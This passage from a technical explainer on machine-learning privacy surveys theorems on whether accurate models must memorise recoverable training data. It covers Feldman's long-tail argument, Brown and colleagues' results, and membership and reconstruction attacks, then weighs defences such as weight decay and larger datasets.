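Differential privacy also changes the advice on weight decay. In ordinary training, weight decay can help an attacker who has only the weights. In private linear regression, it limits how far one example can move the weights, so doubling its strength halves the noise needed for the same privacy budget. When Cairney-Leeming and colleagues varied the settings on synthetic data, the most accurate private models combined strong enough weight decay with a low limit on each example's influence. They chose these settings using validation data without counting the choice towards the budget. A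 developer with sensitive data would have to count it, since the choice of settings can reveal something about the examples.

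## Whether accurate learning requires recoverable data

Most of the defences so far can lower accuracy. This may be a weakness of these particular methods, or it may be unavoidable if every accurate model has to contain recoverable training data. For some learning problems, theorists have proved that accurate models must hold a lot of information about their training examples. It is much less clear that this applies to ordinary datasets.

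Some of the proofs show only that a model must fit the labels of individual examples. Others show that it must hold information about the inputs, or that an attacker can use its weights to identify or recover training examples.

### Rare subgroups and their labels

Feldman's argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* is about labels. It has four premises, where $n$ is the number of training examples:

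1. The data consist of many subgroups, such as one species of bird photographed in flight, and a learner often cannot work out a subgroup's label from examples of other subgroups.
2. Subgroups with a frequency of about $1/n$ together make up a substantial share of the population.
3. The learner does not know how common each subgroup is.
4. Fitting one example improves predictions for the rest of its subgroup.

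A learner that sees only one training example from a subgroup cannot tell whether the subgroup is common enough to matter. To get close to the best possible accuracy, it has to fit all such examples, including those from subgroups that will almost never appear again.

Suppose that half of a population belongs to 500 subgroups that each make up 0.1% of it, and the other half to 500,000 subgroups that each make up 0.0001%. Each subgroup has one of two labels, chosen at random. A training set of 1,000 examples will contain about 684 that are alone in their subgroup, 184 from the larger subgroups and 500 from the tiny ones. A learner that fits all 684, and guesses for subgroups it has not seen, is wrong on about 34% of new examples. If it also guesses for the subgroups of those 684, it is wrong on about 43%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 184 examples in the larger subgroups. If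 the learner could distinguish these from the other 500, it could ignore the 500 and its error rate would rise by only about 0.025 percentage points.

Feldman proved a general version of this calculation. Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. A learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ for every lone example that it misclassifies, where

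$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. In the example, $\tau_1$ is about 0.027%, and guessing misclassifies about 342 of the 684, which gives the difference of 9 percentage points.

The accuracy lost by ignoring every lone example depends heavily on the second premise. If the 500 larger subgroups were instead 25 subgroups of 2% each, the training set would contain about 20 examples of each, and the loss would be almost zero.

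Some evidence suggests that real image datasets have the kind of long tail the theorem requires. Feldman describes later experiments in which he and Chiyuan Zhang found examples in standard image datasets whose labels the models had memorised. Removing these examples from the training set significantly reduced accuracy, and some of the examples each helped the model classify a single similar-looking test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

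None of this requires a model to store its inputs, since the 684 labels in the example are only 684 bits. The theorem is therefore an argument only against defences that stop a model from fitting individual examples.

### Tasks that require the inputs themselves

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proved a stronger result about inputs. In one of its tasks, each example is a string of $d$ bits, labelled with the subgroup it belongs to. Each subgroup has a small set of fixed positions where all its members have the same values. The bits at the other positions are random and irrelevant to the label. A learner that has seen only one member of a subgroup cannot determine which positions are fixed, and therefore which bits it can safely discard.

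Suppose there are 1,000 subgroups with one training example each, and every string has 10,000 positions, 400 of them fixed within each subgroup. A new string agrees with the training example from its own subgroup at about 5,200 positions, and with an example from another subgroup at about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. That gap of four standard deviations means a wrong subgroup rarely matches as well as the right one. If the model kept only half of each training example, the gap would shrink to 2.8 standard deviations, and about two wrong subgroups would typically match as well as the right one. The model therefore needs to keep the irrelevant positions too, because a single example doesn't show which positions are fixed.

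The general argument has these premises:

1. A constant fraction of the training examples are alone in their subgroup. With as many equally common subgroups as examples, this fraction is about 37%.
2. Each example mixes useful details with irrelevant ones, and the learner cannot tell them apart.
3. The subgroups are independent, so examples of one reveal nothing about another.
4. The learner's accuracy is close to the best possible for a training set of that size.

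The model must therefore hold an amount of information proportional to $nd$, the size of the whole training set in bits. Brown and colleagues measure this information for an observer who already knows the full data distribution, so the total counts only details specific to the training examples, not general knowledge about the task. For a task modelled on predicting the next symbol in a text, they prove that the model must hold nearly everything about a large subset of its examples.

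These results apply to every learning algorithm and every kind of model, so any defence that keeps this information out of the weights reduces accuracy on these tasks.

Although the model holds information about its training examples, the theorem does not show that an attacker could extract them in a reasonable time. Brown and colleagues tested this separately by training logistic regression models and neural networks on synthetic data from the subgroup-labelling task, then attacking them through queries alone. On average, they recovered more than 97% of the bits of the lone examples. The logistic regression result fits the earlier argument that a linear head exposes a class with only one training example.

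### How extra examples reduce the need

Brown and colleagues' result depends on lone examples, so it weakens as the training set grows. With $N$ equally common subgroups, a training set of the order of $N \log N$ examples will probably contain no lone examples. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) worked out how quickly the need to memorise falls as each subgroup gains examples.

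They consider a learner that has $n$ examples of one subgroup and has to tell new members from background data. In one version, the background is a cloud of points around the origin in $d$ dimensions. The subgroup is a similar cloud around an unknown centre, just far enough away that a single example is enough to learn from. The proof goes as follows:

1. A model that recognises new members must hold at least a fixed amount of information about a new member that it has never seen.
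2. All of this information came through the training examples. In high dimensions, two members of the subgroup resemble each other only slightly, so the model's information about a new member is at most about $n/d$ of its information about the training examples.
3. The model must therefore hold information of the order of $d/n$ about the training examples.
4. Some of this describes the subgroup's centre, which the model needs for the task. Subtracting that part leaves an amount of the same order.

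$d/n$ is the total for all $n$ examples. With ten examples instead of one, the total falls to a tenth and the average per example to a hundredth. Feldman and colleagues also found simple algorithms that memorise no more than $d/n$, apart from logarithmic factors, when $n$ is at most about $\sqrt d$. In a version of the problem with binary data, a learner needs to memorise almost nothing once $n$ reaches about $\sqrt d \log d$. For $d = 768$, these thresholds are about 28 and 184 examples per subgroup, though the theory leaves out constant factors.

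For the fixed-position task of Brown and colleagues, the need falls much faster, in proportion to $d/4^n$. A position is known to be irrelevant as soon as two examples differ there, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant positions. The positions still left are then more likely to be fixed, so the model also needs a smaller share of them.

The two rates are so different that a developer could not use either to decide how much data to collect. Both are also lower limits, so an ordinary training procedure may memorise far more than the task requires. In that case, a better procedure could improve privacy without losing accuracy.

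When the data contain many subgroups, each adds to the total memorisation needed by an amount that depends on its own number of examples. New examples therefore reduce the need to memorise only if they come from subgroups already in the training set.

### Accuracy on every distribution

In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) ask what a learner must reveal about its training data to be accurate on every possible data distribution.

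In stochastic convex optimisation, a learner receives $n$ examples and chooses weights $\theta$ from a convex set, meaning one with no holes or dents. The loss $f(\theta, z)$ on an example $z$ is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also global. The learner succeeds if its average loss on new data is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. Here $\varepsilon$ is an error, not a privacy budget. Training a linear head with the logistic loss and a limit on the size of the weights is one such problem. Good algorithms need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, however many dimensions the data have.

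The theorem uses a simple problem, finding the direction of a distribution's mean. Each example $z$ has $d$ coordinates, each equal to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, so its length is 1. The weights $\theta$ have length at most 1, and the loss is $-\theta^\top z$, which is lowest on average when $\theta$ points in the direction of the mean.

An accurate learner's weights must point roughly towards the mean, whatever the distribution. The learner has to estimate this direction from its training examples, so its weights line up slightly with each of them. In high dimensions, the weights line up far less with a new example, and an attacker can detect the difference.

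The simplest learner, which outputs the average of its examples, shows how large the difference can be. With 100 examples that have a million coordinates each and a mean near zero, the inner product of the average with a training example is about 0.01, because that example makes up a hundredth of the average. With a new example, it is about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, so training examples stand out by 100 standard deviations.

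Attias and colleagues studied learners that reach error $\varepsilon$ on every distribution with about the minimum number of examples. They proved that if $d$ is at least of the order of $n^2\log n$, then for every such learner there is a distribution on which an attacker has a substantial chance of identifying a constant fraction of the training examples. This attacker almost never mistakes a new example for a training example.

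The exposure cannot be limited to a few examples either. Attias and colleagues proved that in this setting, a learner that uses about the minimum number of examples cannot in general compute its answer from a small fraction of them. By contrast, a support vector machine, a classic linear classifier, depends only on a small subset of its data, the margin examples.

More data helps because a learner with more examples than it needs can train on a random subset of the necessary size. The number of exposed examples then stays the same as the training set grows, so the share exposed falls.

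### From identifying examples to recovering them

Attias and colleagues' attacker has to hold an example before testing it. Levi and Dagan turn such a test into reconstruction by letting the attacker design the data, as in the earlier example of 100 training examples from a list of 100,000 candidates. The steps of the proof explain those numbers, for a failure probability of about $\delta = 0.1$:

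1. The attacker draws $n^2/\delta$ candidates from a distribution on which the membership test works. With a list this long, the $n$ random draws that form the training set are unlikely to include the same candidate twice.
2. After training, the attacker tests every candidate against the weights. A false-positive rate of about $\delta^2/n^2$ keeps the expected number of false alarms to about 0.1.
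3. The attacker outputs every candidate that passes. If the test detects a fraction $q$ of training examples, the output contains about $qn$ of them and probably nothing else.

The averaging learner outputs an average of 100 vectors, which does not determine the vectors, for the same reason that the weights of a linear head do not determine its training examples. But an attacker who has the list of candidates only has to decide which ones contributed to the average, and a difference of 100 standard deviations makes that easy.

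An attacker with a complete list of possible examples hardly needs to reconstruct one from scratch, so Levi and Dagan also designed a distribution with far too many possible examples to list. They divide the examples into $n^2/\delta$ categories. Each category fixes the signs of a few coordinates and splits the rest into about $d^{1/4}$ blocks. All the coordinates in a block share a sign, but the combination of block signs varies between members of the category. With $d = 10^8$, a category has 100 blocks and so about $10^{30}$ members.

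The attacker builds only one candidate per category. For each block, the attacker takes the sign of a weighted sum of the learner's weights in that block. If the training set contains a member of that category that left a detectable trace in the weights, these signs should match that member's signs. The attacker keeps the candidate if it passes the membership test. According to the theorem, this recovers a constant fraction of the training set exactly, in a practical number of steps.

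### How much depends on the assumptions

Levi and Dagan proved that an attacker who doesn't know the distribution's mean can estimate it from fresh samples, and the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. But the attacker still designs the categories and blocks, and an attacker targeting a set of medical scans would not have such a precise plan of the data.

The hard distribution also depends on the learner, and Levi and Dagan proved that this dependence is unavoidable with a training set of the usual size. For any single distribution known in advance, they construct a learner that leaks almost nothing on it. This learner checks whether the average of its examples is close to the known mean. If so, it outputs an answer prepared beforehand, and otherwise it trains as usual. It remains accurate on every distribution, but on the known one its output reveals only that the check succeeded.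 Such a learner would be useless in practice, because a developer who already had the answer would not need the training data. But the construction suggests that public knowledge about a task can replace some of what a model would otherwise learn from private examples, and a public backbone may help in this way.

The requirement that a learner be accurate on all distributions is the furthest from practice. A hospital needs a classifier that works on its patients' scans, and it doesn't matter if the same training procedure fails on artificial vectors of plus and minus signs. The theorems show that a learner accurate on every distribution leaks training data on at least one of them, but this doesn't mean that the hospital's classifier leaks its scans.

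The attack on categories also needs the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as $n^8$, which is $10^{16}$ for $n = 100$ examples. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has only 150,528 dimensions.

A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes very high accuracy. It applies only if $n$ is at most $1/(13{,}824\,\varepsilon^2)$, so with 100 examples the error must be below about 0.00085. Levi and Dagan do not show that any learner achieves this, and a rough calculation suggests that none can. If the mean has length 0.1, the random error in an average of 100 examples is about as long as the mean and at right angles to it. The average therefore points about 45 degrees away from the mean, which gives an excess loss of about 0.03. A learner that knows nothing else about the mean cannot do much better. The theorem would need much better constants to cover learners that exist. The simpler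 reduction does not have this restriction, but it needs the list.

### Real datasets and rare groups

The theorems of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues are closer to practice because they describe data with many rare subgroups. However, the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* concludes that it is unclear whether such results extend to more typical datasets.

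The main doubt about the theorems concerns their assumption that subgroups are independent. A rare species of bird shares wings, feathers and a beak with common ones, so a model can learn much about it from other pictures. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption greatly simplifies real language and images, but they expect weaker results to hold without it, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details that the learner cannot separate. A good backbone probably helps separate them, since it discards much of the irrelevant detail before the data reaches the head. The head could then need to memorise much less than the theorems suggest, though nobody has measured this.

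According to the theory, memorising the few examples from a rare group leaves the people in that group more exposed, but a defence that prevents this will probably make the model less accurate for the whole group. Feldman uses the theory to explain why, in experiments, privacy protection and model compression reduced accuracy most for less common groups.

Average accuracy can hide this loss. If a condition affects 20 patients in 20,000, a classifier that misclassifies all 20 loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Developers testing a defence should therefore measure accuracy separately for small groups, although a group of 20 is too small for a precise estimate.

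### What the theorems imply for the four defences

Using fewer parameters conflicts most directly with the result of Brown and colleagues. In the example with 1,000 strings of 10,000 bits, the training set contains 10 million bits. Small language models have a measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so storing the whole set would take about 2.8 million parameters. The theorem requires a model to store only some constant fraction of the set, but a model with far fewer parameters would have to lose accuracy. Brown and colleagues also show that, with plenty of examples per subgroup, a much smaller model can be accurate on some of their tasks because it has to store only the fixed positions. A smaller model therefore makes most sense when the training set has many examples of every subgroup.

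The results on labels are less restrictive for a linear head, which can fit almost any 100 labelled embeddings with a single weighted sum. Feldman also proved that a linear classifier with a large margin can extend one example's label to the rest of its subgroup if different subgroups are nearly at right angles. A two-class linear head may therefore be able to fit lone examples without making them recoverable from the weights alone. This reasoning does not apply to a head with many classes and one example in each, the case Brown and colleagues attacked successfully.

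A larger training set is the only one of the four defences that reduces the need to memorise training data. The other three limit what the weights can hold or make it harder to extract.

Dropping weight decay does not change the information an accurate model must contain. The theorems of Brown and colleagues cover models trained with or without weight decay, and random starting weights cannot completely hide that information unless the model also loses accuracy. On the tasks the theorems cover, dropping weight decay can at most make the training examples harder to extract.
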